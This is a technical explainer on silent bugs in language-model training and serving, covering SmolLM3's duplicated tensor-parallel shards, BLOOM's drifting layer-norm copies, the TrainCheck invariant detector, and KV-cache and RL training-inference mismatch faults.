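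PyTorch's standard tool for data-parallel training incidentally performs a similar check. By default, it raises an error at the next step if any trainable weight received no gradient. The same fault can therefore be silent on one GPU but stop the run on eight, unless the user has turned on the option that allows unused weights. Jahan and colleagues' learned detector uses measurements inside the model to attribute issue 11903 to a stale projection, but for this fault the direct test is simpler and gives a definite answer.

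### SmolLM3's restart after a trillion tokens

SmolLM3 used all of its query, key and value projections, but half of them may have duplicated the other half. The team suspected a problem after about one trillion training tokens because the model was scoring below its 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor.

The team had few possible causes to investigate because it had already tested its changes to the architecture and data in smaller runs. This followed Hugging Face's stated rule of never changing a proven baseline without first testing that the change helps. But the team had not separately tested tensor parallelism, which split each layer of SmolLM3 across two GPUs. The model's predecessor had fit on one.

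In the team's test with a smaller model, the loss was higher with tensor parallelism than without it because every rank used the same random seed to draw its starting weights. After the team gave each rank its own seed, the runs with and without tensor parallelism matched.

Ordinary experiments were unlikely to reveal this fault. If a team compares two data mixtures and uses tensor parallelism for both, the fault raises the loss of both runs, and the better mixture probably still has the lower loss. The fault also occurred in software with a good reputation. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 with its own framework, Nanotron, which the company's comparison of training frameworks lists as battle-tested because it had already been used to train StarCoder and earlier SmolLM models.

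The restart discarded about 1 trillion tokens of training, one eleventh of the full run's 11 trillion. At the run's announced pace, that is a little over two days of training, or about 20,000 GPU-hours, not counting the diagnostic runs. If the team had found the fault only at the end, it would have lost about 220,000 GPU-hours. The loss in this case was normal only in that it fell smoothly.

### How equal seeds can halve the width of a layer

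Tensor parallelism gives each rank a part, or shard, of a layer's matrices. For a feed-forward layer on two ranks, the output is

y = f(xA₁)B₁ + f(xA₂)B₂

Both ranks receive the full input x. Each uses its own A and B to compute one of the two terms, and the ranks then add their results. The function f acts on each number separately.

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to y. Since y is a sum, the same g reaches both ranks. The gradients on rank r are

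∂L/∂B_r = f(xA_r)ᵀ g

∂L/∂A_r = xᵀ [(g B_rᵀ) ⊙ f′(xA_r)]

where ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. These formulas contain x and g, which are the same on both ranks, and the rank's own weights. If A₁ = A₂ and B₁ = B₂ at the start, the two ranks therefore compute identical gradients. AdamW works out each weight's step from that weight's value and gradient history, so it moves both shards in the same way. They are still identical after the first step, and by the same argument after every later one. The layer then computes

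y = 2 f(xA₁)B₁

which is the output of a layer half as wide, multiplied by two.

Equal seeds on two tensor-parallel ranks can also duplicate attention heads. Each rank holds half of the heads, with their QKV projections and the matching rows of the output matrix, and the ranks add their outputs. In a model like Sengupta's, with eight heads, the two ranks would hold four different heads and a copy of each. Every copy computes attention scores and receives gradients and updates like any other head, so none looks idle.

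Split across T ranks, the layer would have only 1/T of its apparent width. Engineers usually choose T to make a model fit in memory, so a setting that should not affect the result would determine how much of the model is useful.

Equal seeds also make the layer's output larger at the start of training. The outputs of two independent shards partly cancel, so their sum is typically √2 times the size of one output. Two identical outputs add up to twice the size of one, which is √2 times the intended size. Normalization before the next layer hides most of this difference. It would not trigger a loss alarm either, because an untrained model predicts almost at random with or without the fault.

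### Whether SmolLM3's shards stayed identical

The shards stay identical only if they start with the same weights, which requires the ranks to draw weights of the same shapes in the same order from the same seed. They must also receive the same input and the same gradient from the sum, which tensor parallelism ensures for attention and feed-forward layers. Random operations such as dropout must draw the same random values on both ranks, and the optimizer must update equal weights in the same way. SmolLM3 appears to have met all these conditions.

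The last condition is that both ranks round their results the same way. Some GPU routines for attention add numbers in a varying order, so the gradients on the two ranks can differ in the last digit. The shards would then no longer be exactly equal, and the difference may or may not grow.

A layer with a single number in each shard shows what can happen. Let y = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, and let the optimizer be plain gradient descent with learning rate η. Write d_a for a₁ − a₂ and d_b for b₁ − b₂. One step changes them as follows:

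d_a → d_a − ηg d_b

d_b → d_b − ηg d_a

Each step therefore multiplies d_a + d_b by (1 − ηg) and d_a − d_b by (1 + ηg). If both differences are exactly zero, they stay at zero, but if rounding has made them nonzero, one of the two combinations grows while the other shrinks. The growth continues only while g keeps the same sign. In real training g changes from batch to batch, so much of the growth may cancel. Rounding could separate the copies quickly, slowly or hardly at all, and this small example cannot show which happened in a model with billions of weights.

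The word embeddings are an exception. Frameworks usually split the embedding table by vocabulary, so each rank stores the vectors of different tokens. With equal seeds, every token on one rank starts with the same vector as some token on the other. These pairs separate early in training because different tokens occur in different contexts and receive different gradients.

The benchmark scores are compatible with the two halves of every attention and feed-forward layer having stayed identical. In that case, SmolLM3 would have had somewhat more than 1.5 billion distinct parameters, about as many as its predecessor, and could plausibly have scored slightly lower, as it did. This is weak evidence, because the two models also differed in their training data and architecture. Subtracting one shard from the other in a checkpoint from the abandoned run would show whether the halves were still identical.

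Correcting the seed and continuing from the last checkpoint would not have been enough, because the program uses the seed to draw the starting weights, and loading a checkpoint replaces those with the saved ones. If the saved shards were identical, the derivation shows that they would have stayed identical under the corrected code. Adding a little random noise to one shard would have let them become different, but the model would already have trained on a trillion tokens with too few distinct weights. With 10 trillion tokens still to go, restarting was safer.

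Computing the correlation between corresponding shards on different ranks before the first step takes seconds and would have caught the fault. The correlation is 1 for shards drawn from the same seed and close to zero for independent random weights, with a typical size of 1/√n for n weights, or about 0.0007 for two million. The usual test of tensor parallelism splits one existing set of weights across the ranks and compares the output with that of the unsplit layer. It misses the fault because it checks the layer's arithmetic, which was correct in SmolLM3, and not how the weights were initialized.

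The check has to distinguish weights that are split across ranks from weights that every rank copies in full. Normalization weights are usually copied in full and should be equal on all ranks. In BLOOM-176B, an earlier open model, these copies drifted apart.

### A memorization test for saved adapters

Resolve AI, which builds AI agents for running software systems, had almost the opposite problem from SmolLM3. Its software treated two different shards as copies and kept only one. The company was training LoRA adapters for a large mixture-of-experts model on several GPUs. The loss fell cleanly, but the finished model scored worse than expected, and its tool calls went wrong from the first call. To find out why, the engineers trained the model on a small dataset until it could reproduce every example word for word. The training loss was about 0.0001 nats, but when they loaded the saved model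 into the serving program, the loss on the same examples was about 0.03.

Memorization brings the expected loss close to zero, so even a small error is obvious. At a loss of 0.03, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 97%, but its probability of reproducing a memorized tool call of 100 tokens exactly is only about 5%, compared with 99% at a loss of 0.0001. On ordinary text with a loss of 2 nats, the same rise of 0.03 would be only 1.5%, and nobody would know what the correct loss was.

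The engineers then changed one part of the process at a time. Full fine-tuning without LoRA showed no gap, which ruled out the distributed training code. Seven ways of running the saved adapter all gave a loss between about 0.025 and 0.058, which suggested that the file was wrong. A test inside the training program confirmed this, because the loss on the memorized data was almost the same as in training just before saving, but about 50 times higher after saving and reloading. Under tensor parallelism, each rank held a different part of the adapter under the same name. The routine that saved only the adapters treated these parts as duplicates, wrote one to disk and dropped the others. Saving the full model avoided the problem but produced larger files.

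The training loss was normal in this case because training was correct. The loss was computed from the weights in memory, but the saved file contained only some of them.

Resolve AI also reports a rounding error that the missing weights had masked. Adding an adapter's small correction to a much larger weight in bfloat16 loses many of the correction's digits. In the worst layer, the results of merging the adapter into the weights and applying it separately differed by 19.75% in bfloat16 and by 2.5% in FP16, a more precise 16-bit format. The company recommends at least FP16 for applying adapters. It doesn't say how much this error alone raised the loss once the files were complete, so its practical importance is unclear.

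A memorization test would also expose the fault in issue 11903 if every adapter were disconnected, because the model could not memorize anything. If some adapters still worked, they might be enough to learn a small dataset, and the test could pass. The test would not help with SmolLM3, because a model with half its intended width can easily memorize a few hundred examples and would reproduce them just as well after saving and reloading.

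## BLOOM-176B: normalization weights that drifted apart

In BLOOM, an open multilingual language model with 176 billion parameters, copies of the same weights drifted apart when they should have stayed equal. SmolLM3 appears to have had the opposite fault three years later, training with identical weights on ranks that should have held different ones.

Hundreds of researchers built BLOOM (BigScience Workshop, *BLOOM*, 2024). It trained on 384 GPUs for about three and a half months, from March to July 2022, using roughly a million GPU-hours (Hugging Face, *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*). The fault was present from the early steps, but the loss curve looked normal throughout.

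### Normalization and its copies

Each attention and feed-forward layer reads a normalized copy of the residual stream. BLOOM makes this copy with LayerNorm, an older relative of RMSNorm that also subtracts the mean. Triton's *Layer Normalization*, a tutorial for a GPU programming language, gives the formula:

z = (x − mean(x)) / √(var(x) + ε) · γ + β

Here x is a token's vector in the residual stream, ε is a tiny constant, and γ and β are a learned weight and bias for each feature (entry) of the vector. If x is (2, 4, 6, 8), the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the normalized entries are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A vector ten times as large gives the same four numbers. Since the division removes the vector's scale, γ sets how strongly the next layer receives each feature.

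Tensor parallelism splits the large matrices of that next layer across ranks, but every rank multiplies its part by the whole vector z. Each rank normalizes the full vector itself, with its own complete copy of γ and β, because splitting the normalization and exchanging the results would take extra communication. The copies take little memory. BigScience lists 70 layers and a width of 14,336, so with two normalizations per layer, the model has about 4 million normalization weights and biases, or 0.002% of its parameters.

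The copies of γ should remain equal without the ranks synchronizing them. They start with the same values. In the backward pass, the ranks sum their gradients for z, and each rank computes the gradient for its γ from that sum. The copies then stay equal as long as the optimizer treats them all alike. BLOOM's training program never compared the copies.

Sequence parallelism, which engineers developed after BLOOM's training, adds another way for the copies to drift apart. Each rank normalizes only its own slice of the token sequence, as the Kempner Institute's *Tensor parallelism* describes, so its gradient for γ comes only from those tokens. If a program didn't add the ranks' gradients together before the update, the copies would receive different updates.

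### Clipping on the first rank only

Gradient clipping needs two passes over the gradients. The first computes the overall norm. If a weight has a copy on every rank, the program counts only the first rank's copy, so that the weight enters the norm once. The second pass scales the gradients down so that their norm meets the limit, and it must include every copy.

BLOOM used the BF16Optimizer from Microsoft's DeepSpeed library, which collected the gradients for both passes with one function and a switch called `for_clipping`. Jiang and colleagues traced the fault to this function, which skipped the duplicates when it collected gradients to clip. The first rank therefore updated its normalization weights with clipped gradients, while the other ranks used unclipped ones.

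AdamW would cancel much of this difference. It divides m, a running average of the gradient, by √v, where v is a running average of the squared gradient, so a gradient that is always ten times too large gives almost the same step as a correct one. The copies separate when the amount of clipping changes. Suppose a weight has had a steady gradient g, and then one batch produces gradients ten times larger, which clipping reduces to their usual size. The first rank again receives g and takes a normal step, while the others receive the unclipped 10g. With averaging settings of 0.9 and 0.95, their m rises to 1.9g and their v to 5.95g², so their step is 1.9/√5.95, or about 0.78 of the normal one. Their steps remain too small for dozens of updates because v takes longer than m to recover.

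BLOOM's training used a new optimizer for bfloat16, which Olatunji Ruwase of the DeepSpeed team wrote in January 2022, two months before training began. Hugging Face had already spent months trying to train a 104-billion-parameter model in FP16, whose narrow range made the loss diverge repeatedly. BigScience's setup notes show that the BLOOM run used a branch of DeepSpeed that its developers had not yet merged into the main code.

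The commit that later brought this work into DeepSpeed, *bf16+pipeline parallelism*, lists the fix as "Also clip all tp rank parameters". It also lists "Matching loss with fp16", so the developers had evidently compared the new optimizer's loss with the old one's. That comparison was a reasonable check on the arithmetic, but it could hardly have revealed copies of the weights that differed by a fraction of a percent.

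Some code has made the opposite mistake and treated split weights as copies. DeepSpeed's *Fix a convergence issues in TP topology caused by incorrect grad_norm*, from 2024, addresses code that joined both kinds of weight into one list and gave the whole list a single label. As a result, only the first rank's part of the split weights counted in the gradient norm.

### Two ranks that scale one feature by 1.00 and 1.03

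Suppose the copies of γ for one feature have drifted to 1.00 on rank 0 and 1.03 on rank 1. Write x̂ for the normalized vector before γ. If all other features have a γ of 1 and the biases are zero, the feed-forward layer computes

y = f(x̂ A₀) B₀ + f(x̂ D A₁) B₁

where D multiplies this one feature by 1.03 and leaves the rest alone. If the feature has the value 2, the half of the layer on rank 0 receives 2.00 and the half on rank 1 receives 2.06. In an attention layer, half of the heads would read the feature at one strength and half at the other.

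The network is still sound because it computes exactly what a correct model would if its γ were 1.00 everywhere and one row of A₁ were 3% larger. The matrices on rank 1 have adapted to the larger input during training. The training loss is therefore accurate for this network and should look normal.

The trouble comes when a program merges the ranks' parts into one checkpoint, because the merged model has room for only one γ.

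| | Scale on rank 0's half | Scale on rank 1's half |
|---|---|---|
| During training | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Merged, keeping rank 0's copy | 1.00 | 1.00 (2.9% too small) |
| Merged, averaging the copies | 1.015 (1.5% too large) | 1.015 (1.5% too small) |

Either way, part of the layer receives inputs that differ from those it trained on. An error of 1.5% in one feature is harmless, but BLOOM has 14,336 features at each of 140 normalizations, and errors from earlier layers feed into later ones.

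Further training with the corrected code does not close the gap, so someone has to repair the weights too. Both ranks compute the gradient for γ from the same summed gradient for z, even after the copies have diverged. That gradient measures how the loss would change if both copies moved together, and the program never computes how it would change if they moved closer. Once the clipping is correct, the copies soon move in parallel, 0.03 apart. The ranks also send slightly different gradients back to earlier layers, because each multiplies the signal by its own γ.

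### Ten days to notice and four to repair

Jiang and colleagues report that it took 10 days to notice the fault and 4 more to diagnose and fix it. Elsewhere, their technical report instead gives 9 further days to merge the weights and limit the damage, and 12 days to diagnose and resolve the problem. A total of 14 days fits the dates better. BLOOM's training began on 11 March 2022, the repair was under discussion on 24 March, and the team was preparing to restart training on 25 March.

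The mismatch becomes visible when someone merges the ranks' checkpoints. Teams do this before using or fine-tuning a trained model, or during training if they have to spread the model over a different number of GPUs. According to Jiang and colleagues, the BLOOM team came across the fault while investigating another error, months before it needed a finished model.

BLOOM's loss fell without a visible disturbance, but no one trained a fault-free twin of the 176-billion-parameter model, so the loss could not be compared with that of a correct run. The gradient norm did not reveal the fault because the affected weights were such a small part of the model. Comparing the model's data-parallel copies would not have revealed it either, because all eight copies, each on 48 GPUs, made the same mistake on the same ranks. The residual-growth check in *TrainSDC* compares GPUs in this way and would probably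 have missed the fault too.

To measure the damage from merging, Jiang and colleagues reproduced the fault in a small transformer trained on program code, with four tensor-parallel ranks and two data-parallel copies. After 2,000 steps, merging raised the loss by 0.014 nats on validation text and 0.032 on test text. After 4,000 steps, the increases were 0.033 and 0.047, or 3.05% and 4.67%. The damage was still growing when the experiment ended. BLOOM's size and clipping history were too different to safely extend the trend to it, but a fault that lasted all three and a half months of its training could have left a much larger gap.

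The pull request *Sync layer norm* by thomasw21 (2022) added a stopgap that averaged γ and β across the ranks each time a normalization ran, so that all ranks computed with the same values until the team could correct the optimizer's 32-bit copies of the weights. Averaging the stored bfloat16 weights once would have had no lasting effect, because the optimizer updates the 32-bit copies and then overwrites the bfloat16 weights with the result.

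In the first version of this repair, the function that added up the ranks' weights mistakenly overwrote the stored weight with the sum. With two ranks, a weight of 1 would have become 2 after one forward pass and 4 after the next. A test that resumed training from a checkpoint crashed because the optimizer's gradient norm was not above zero. In the next version, thomasw21 copied the weights before adding them, and the crash disappeared.

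As the table shows, averaging is only an approximate repair. The normalizations inside the blocks can be repaired exactly. A script could set γ to 1.00 on both ranks and multiply the matching row of A₁ by 1.03, which leaves every output unchanged, and move differences in β into the next layer's bias. But about three months of training remained, so the network had plenty of time to adjust to the averages. The team could apparently keep its first two weeks of training, which had taken almost 130,000 GPU-hours.

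BigScience's *Update training statistics* gives a final training loss of 1.939 nats after 95,000 steps and a validation loss of 2.061. Without a matching run that lacked the fault, nobody can tell whether the fault affected either loss.

A direct check would have caught the error at the first step with clipping, but only if someone had thought to add it beforehand. In this check, each rank computes a fingerprint of its normalization weights after every update, and the program stops if the fingerprints differ. There are few of these weights and they should be identical on every rank, so the check needs no threshold or estimate of run-to-run variation.

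### Learning the rules from correct runs

*Training with Confidence* uses the BLOOM fault as its main example. Its system, TrainCheck, automatically looks for rules of this kind, which hold at every step of a correct run. Jiang and colleagues call them training invariants.

Jiang and colleagues got the idea from their study of 88 silent errors. The symptoms were often slow and noisy, but many of the causes were precise and took effect early. In one case, PyTorch's compiler failed to notice a change in how the program used the model. If a developer ran a single step without a backward pass, the model stopped updating from then on. A check that each optimizer step changes some weights would catch this immediately, while the loss would show it only eventually. They had first expected to need probabilistic rules because training is random, but they concluded that the randomness mostly disappears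 if one checks individual operations instead of overall results.

TrainCheck first runs example programs that its users believe are correct, and records function calls and changes to the model and optimizer. It stores a short fingerprint of each tensor instead of its values. A 70-million-parameter model on two GPUs still produces about 92,000 records, or 50 megabytes, per step.

The system then fills in five rule templates. One requires two values to stay equal, and another requires a certain event to occur during a call, such as the weights changing during an optimizer step. The remaining three concern the order of calls, their arguments and their outputs. For each candidate rule, TrainCheck collects the cases in the record where the rule holds and those where it fails, and looks for conditions that distinguish the two groups.

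A simplified record from the BLOOM example has three entries:

```
weight               rank   split across ranks   fingerprint
layernorm.weight     0      no                   411977
layernorm.weight     1      no                   411977
dense_h_to_4h.bias   1      yes                  650462
```

The candidate rule is that two weights have equal values. It holds for the first two entries but fails when either is paired with the third. The two matching entries have the same name, come from different ranks and belong to a weight that is not split. Both are also on a GPU, but so is the third entry, so TrainCheck drops that condition. The resulting rule is that copies of an unsplit weight on different tensor-parallel ranks must be equal at any given step.

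Without its conditions, the rule failed on pairs of weights 38 times for every time it passed in the example run, so a method that keeps only frequent patterns would discard it. TrainCheck keeps a rule, however often it fails, if it finds conditions that are true in every passing case and false in every failing one. If no single set of conditions works, it splits the passing cases into groups and searches again, which is how it finds that weights must also match across data-parallel copies. It rejects rules for which it finds no such conditions. For example, it rejects the rule that a tensor is on a GPU if and only if it needs a gradient, which holds 99% of the time but only by coincidence.

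To check a real training run, TrainCheck records only what the selected rules need. For the BLOOM rule, it reads the weights once per step. Jiang and colleagues inferred this rule from an official example that used DeepSpeed's older FP16 optimizer, then tested it on a program with the faulty bfloat16 optimizer. Clipping began at the second step, and TrainCheck raised an alarm at the third. A difference of 10⁻⁸ in one weight is enough to trigger the alarm. The weights differed only between tensor-parallel copies, not data-parallel ones, which suggested that the fault was in the handling of unsplit weights.

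### Eighteen of twenty errors

For the main test, Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real errors, six from their study and 14 new ones. TrainCheck detected 18, each within one step of the cause taking effect. Its reports identified the exact cause in ten cases and came close in the other eight.

Monitors of loss, accuracy and gradient norm found two of the 20 errors, both cases in which the model had stopped learning. Two research tools that check tensor shapes, PyTea and NeuRI, found one more. For every detector, an alarm counted only if it did not also appear when the corrected program ran. The loss monitors used the same settings for all 20 errors. Careful tuning might have improved their result a little, but no setting would have caught the errors that barely affect the loss.

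Some of the 18 errors resemble faults in attention. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, several models left dropout on during evaluation when they used FlashAttention, so the same model gave different scores each time. In another error, the code that prepares inputs for the image and text model Pixtral returned only the first item of each batch. The model trained on that item and ignored the rest, which would not have made the loss look abnormal. TrainCheck had learned from a program for a different model, Qwen-VL, that the input and output of this step should match in size.

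One of the errors made the training hang, so it was not strictly silent. Jiang and colleagues designed the five templates after studying errors like these, so the system would probably do worse than 18 of 20 on an unfamiliar set.

The choice of example programs matters even more. The main test used official examples that suited each library. Jiang and colleagues also drew examples at random and measured how many of the 18 errors TrainCheck still found. On average, it found 91% with two earlier runs of the same program under other settings, 82% with two similar programs, and 76% with five random tutorials from the same libraries. The last figure is equal to about 14 of the original 20 errors.

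TrainCheck also helped explain six errors whose symptoms users had already reported in open GitHub issues, but whose causes nobody knew. In one, a model learned nothing after its owner switched to distributed training. The software had replaced the model's weights with new, rearranged ones while the optimizer still held the old ones, much as the adapters in issue 11903 belonged to projections that the model no longer ran. Another of the six produced incomplete checkpoints whenever the user froze some weights before starting DeepSpeed. Developers had fixed three of the six by the time of publication.

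### False alarms and added time

Jiang and colleagues measured false alarms on 63 programs without known errors. The false-positive rate was below 2% when TrainCheck learned its rules from five or six programs for the same kind of task, and below 5% when it learned them from two or three. Six programs can yield about 3,000 rules, which they cut to about 100 for practical use. If the rate is the share of rules that fire wrongly, an engineer would have to dismiss one or two bad rules per program.

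The share of false violations can be much higher when the examples fit poorly. For the optimizer with the old weights, the rules came from a small network for graph data, and 48 of the 100 violations were false. Of these, 26 were raised because the model never called ReLU, which its design does not use, and seven concerned settings such as a dropout rate of 0.5. Of the 52 correct violations, 33 were raised because the AdamW routine had never run. An experienced engineer could quickly separate the false violations from the correct ones, because the false ones formed obvious groups.

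The added time per step is typically less than 2% according to the technical report, but up to 11% in realistic settings according to the conference slides. Tiny models took up to 1.6 times as long because recording adds proportionally more time to their short steps. All these tests ran on servers with at most eight GPUs, and the slowdown on hundreds of GPUs is unknown. Learning the rules took up to 38 hours for the largest set of records, but this happens before training and does not slow it.

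### Errors for which there is no rule

One of the two errors that TrainCheck missed made training stop too early. The steps were correct, but the program miscalculated how many there should be. TrainCheck does not track ordinary Python numbers like this total, because doing so would slow the program far too much. The other error was in a function that saved checkpoints. It built a faulty set of weights in a temporary variable and wrote it to disk, but did not change the model in memory. Resolve AI's incomplete adapter files also came from checkpoint saving, so TrainCheck might well have missed them too.

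TrainCheck also cannot inspect non-Python code such as FlashAttention, and it interferes with PyTorch's compiler. Fingerprints show whether two tensors are equal but not how far apart they are. An attention layer that omits the division by √d_k could therefore pass every check if it makes the expected calls and returns tensors of the expected shape.

A more basic limit is that TrainCheck learns its rules from examples. One of the 18 errors affected mixture-of-experts training in DeepSpeed, and only one of the library's 15 available tutorials trains such a model. Without that tutorial, TrainCheck could not learn the rule. BLOOM's optimizer was new, but a rule learned from the old optimizer still applied because the old one also kept its copies equal. A team that invents a new kind of attention layer may have no correct program that contains it. If the examples have the fault, TrainCheck can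 learn the faulty behaviour as a rule.

A later error in the same optimizer illustrates the problem. DeepSpeed's *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1* (2026) addresses an error that occurred when each GPU processed several small batches, called microbatches, before an update. Each GPU should add up the gradients of all its microbatches, and the GPUs should then average their sums. With certain settings, the optimizer averaged the sums before adding the last microbatch. Each GPU then added only its own gradient for that microbatch and updated its share of the weights. With two GPUs and four microbatches, each update was missing an eighth of the gradient information.

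The BLOOM rule would not have caught this fault, because the GPUs exchange their shares of the weights after each update and so all hold the same, slightly wrong model. The fault was discovered because the loss changed with microbatch size, which should not affect it. In a ten-step test with a 64-million-parameter model, two runs with the same total batch size but different microbatch sizes ended with losses 0.103 nats apart. After the repair, the difference was 0.0002 nats.

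A rule that the summed gradients must be equal on all GPUs just before the update would have exposed the error at the first step. In a test on two GPUs, the sums had norms of 0.2206 and 0.2123 with the fault, and 0.1942 on both GPUs without it. But TrainCheck could have learned this rule only from a run in which the sums were equal, and every run with those settings in the affected versions had the fault.

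## Key-value caches: faults that the training loss never sees

Most of the faults described so far changed the weights that training produced. A fault in the KV cache leaves the weights correct but corrupts the text that the model generates. Ordinary training processes whole texts in parallel and never reads the cache, so the training loss is exactly what it would be with working cache code.

Of the roughly 23 cache faults in the taxonomy by Jahan and colleagues, 65% appeared during inference. The true number of cache-related faults is higher, because the taxonomy sorts faults by component. For example, about seven faults in which cached tokens had the wrong positions are listed under masking.

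### A new token that loses its distances

The taxonomy's opening example is a fault in Hugging Face's code for BERT, which a user reported in 2022 as issue 19045 of the Transformers library. Lightrun's *BertLMHeadModel (w/ relative position embedding) does not work correctly when use_cache = True* reproduces the report and the developers' replies. The fault affected BERT models that generate text and use relative positions. In such a model, the score of the query at position i with the key at position j is

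(q_i · k_j + q_i · r_{i−j}) / √d_k

where r_{i−j} is a learned vector for the distance between the two tokens.

Suppose the cache holds five tokens, at positions 0 to 4, and the program processes a sixth at position 5. Its distances to the six keys should be 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The faulty code numbered the queries and keys by counting the tokens in its current input, which is correct only when the input is the whole text. With a cache, the input is just the new token, so the code gave both the query and the key position 0. It computed a single distance of 0, which PyTorch applied to all six keys.

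The table shows the effect if all six keys match the query equally well and each step of distance lowers the score by 0.5.

| Position of the key | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct distance | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Distance with the fault | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct attention weight | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Weight with the fault | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

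Every number is finite, and both rows of weights sum to one, apart from rounding. The lookup of the distance vector succeeds because 0 is a valid distance. The term q_i · r_0 is the same for every key, so softmax cancels it, as it cancels a key bias. The new token therefore attends as if the model had no distance vectors, although the stored keys and values may still carry some information about word order from earlier layers.

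If only the query's count had restarted at 0, the distances would have been 0, −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5, and the earlier tokens would have appeared to come later in the text. That would not have caused an error message either, because BERT normally reads in both directions and so has vectors for negative distances.

The user showed the fault on a tiny untrained model with one layer. The attention weights with and without the cache differed by at most 0.0011, and the generated text was the same. A Hugging Face developer then tried a trained BERT model, and the printed outputs suggest that the problem is a major one, though the developer at first described it as not a major issue. The logits (the scores that softmax turns into token probabilities) changed by 0.16 to 3.7, and the ratio between the probabilities of two printed tokens fell from about 590 to 17. With the user's correction, the cached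 and uncached logits agreed to all four printed decimals.

Hugging Face had added relative positions and caching to BERT in separate changes. The notes on these changes, in SemanticDiff's *Support various BERT relative position embeddings (2nd)* and *Add caching mechanism to BERT, RoBERTa*, mention tests for each feature, but apparently nobody tested the two together. The caching change adjusted the position numbers for cached tokens, but evidently not the separate count inside the attention layer.

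### Other faults in what the cache holds

A cache entry becomes stale when something it depends on changes after the program stores the entry. Jahan and colleagues describe multi-GPU generation in which one GPU updates the cache while another still uses old values, so their outputs no longer match. Old keys have the same shape as new ones and usually a similar magnitude, so shape and range checks pass.

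In issue 20 of nsa-pytorch, an open implementation of sparse attention, the program computed attention before writing the current token's key and value into the cache. The new token could therefore attend to every earlier token but not to itself. In the example from the table, this would remove the entry with a weight of 0.41, and softmax would spread that weight over the other five, raising the largest of them from 0.25 to 0.43. The residual stream still carries the token past the attention layer, so the output may look only slightly worse. According to Jahan and colleagues, the fix is to write the entry first. Their learned detector recognized this fault but missed another cache fault that arose during generation.

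Attending before writing to the cache can be correct, but the program then has to include the new token's key and value separately. The cache code in TVM, a compiler for machine-learning models, has an explicit setting for the order (Apache's *paged kv cache*).

Position errors can occur when the code counts only the new input, as in BERT, or when an offset is wrong by one. The blog post *about kv cache* describes a small model with seven cached tokens, where the eighth token was given position 0 instead of 7. The post corrects this by starting the count at the number of cached tokens.

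An offset that is wrong by one can be much harder to notice. With rotary embeddings, position affects attention only through the distance between tokens. If the program places every generated token one position too late, distances within the prompt and within the generated text are still correct, but distances between the two are one too large. Most readers would not notice the effect on the text.

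Padding can also cause a miscount. Programs pad the shorter texts in a batch so that all have the same length. In an issue about GPT-2 that Lightrun also reproduces, a user stored the keys and values of a padded batch, added one token to each text, and got somewhat different results than with a full computation. One possible cause is that the program counted the padding. A text of three tokens padded to five would then continue at position 5 instead of 3.

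Some cache faults appear only on long texts. In models with sliding-window attention, some layers use only the most recent tokens, and their caches discard older entries. *Fix mask slicing for models with HybridCache* (Cyrilvallez, 2025) corrected code in the Transformers library that sliced the attention mask wrongly whenever the text was longer than the window. With a window of 4,096 tokens, tests on shorter texts would not have revealed the fault.

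Entries can also leak between requests. Serving programs often keep the keys and values of a common opening, such as a long instruction, and reuse them for later requests that begin the same way. If the program assigns the wrong stored entries to a request, the model continues from somebody else's text. The reply may be fluent and may reveal private information. Jahan and colleagues include this fault in their benchmark, but their real-world example of text from one sequence appearing in another involves a missing mask in batched generation, not a cache.

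### How cached generation affects training

A cache fault can first influence a training run during evaluation. Benchmarks in which the model writes out a solution use the cache, but many multiple-choice benchmarks don't need it. A fault would lower the scores for written solutions and leave the multiple-choice scores unchanged. That pattern is a useful clue to the fault, but a team could easily conclude instead that the model knows many facts and reasons badly.

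In reinforcement learning, the model's generated answers become its training data. A generation engine such as vLLM or SGLang writes several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and a separate trainer makes the better answers more likely. In its basic form, the update for a token y_t that follows the text h_t is proportional to

(R − b) ∇ log π(y_t | h_t)

where R is the answer's reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and π is the probability the model gives the token. The loss in this setting no longer measures prediction error, so engineers mainly watch the reward.

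A cache fault changes which answers the model writes, and therefore the weights trained on them. The reward can still rise, because the trainer reinforces whichever answers scored best. A rising reward is therefore about as weak as a falling loss as evidence that training is working correctly.

### When the engine and the trainer disagree

The trainer processes each finished answer in one pass, without reading the engine's cache. Even when the trainer and the engine are both correct and use the same weights, they give different probabilities. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to different GPU routines, orders of addition and number formats. The average difference is small, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found outliers where the difference reached 1.0,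 meaning that one program was almost certain of a token the other practically ruled out.

The usual correction multiplies a token's contribution to the update by

w_t = π_train(y_t | h_t) / π_gen(y_t | h_t)

with the same weights in both programs. If a faulty cache raises a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.30, the engine picks it three times too often, and w_t = 1/3 compensates for that.

The correction works only if the engine records the probability it used. PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, already contains a ratio of new to old probabilities, but the trainer computes both, so the ratio is 1 at the first update after generation even if the engine's probabilities were different. *QaRL* (2026) therefore treats the mismatch ratio as a separate correction.

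*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* points out that even the right ratio corrects only the choice of the next token, not the distribution of the preceding text. Suppose a cache fault leads the model into a strange opening and then has little effect. The trainer evaluates the later tokens after the same opening, so their ratios are near 1, and the run still trains on too many answers that begin this way.

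In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to repair software. Only about one token in 100,000 had a ratio above 2, but some ratios exceeded 500. A single such token could dominate an update, so they excluded every token with a ratio above 2 from the final recipe.

Another approach is to make the two programs' computations match more closely. *QaRL* does this for engines that generate with low-precision weights by having the trainer imitate that precision. Liu and colleagues instead raised the precision of sensitive steps. Some layers of Qwen3.5 keep a running state, updated at every token, rather than a list of keys and values. Rounding errors build up in that state, so the team stored it and its learned decay rate in 32 bits.

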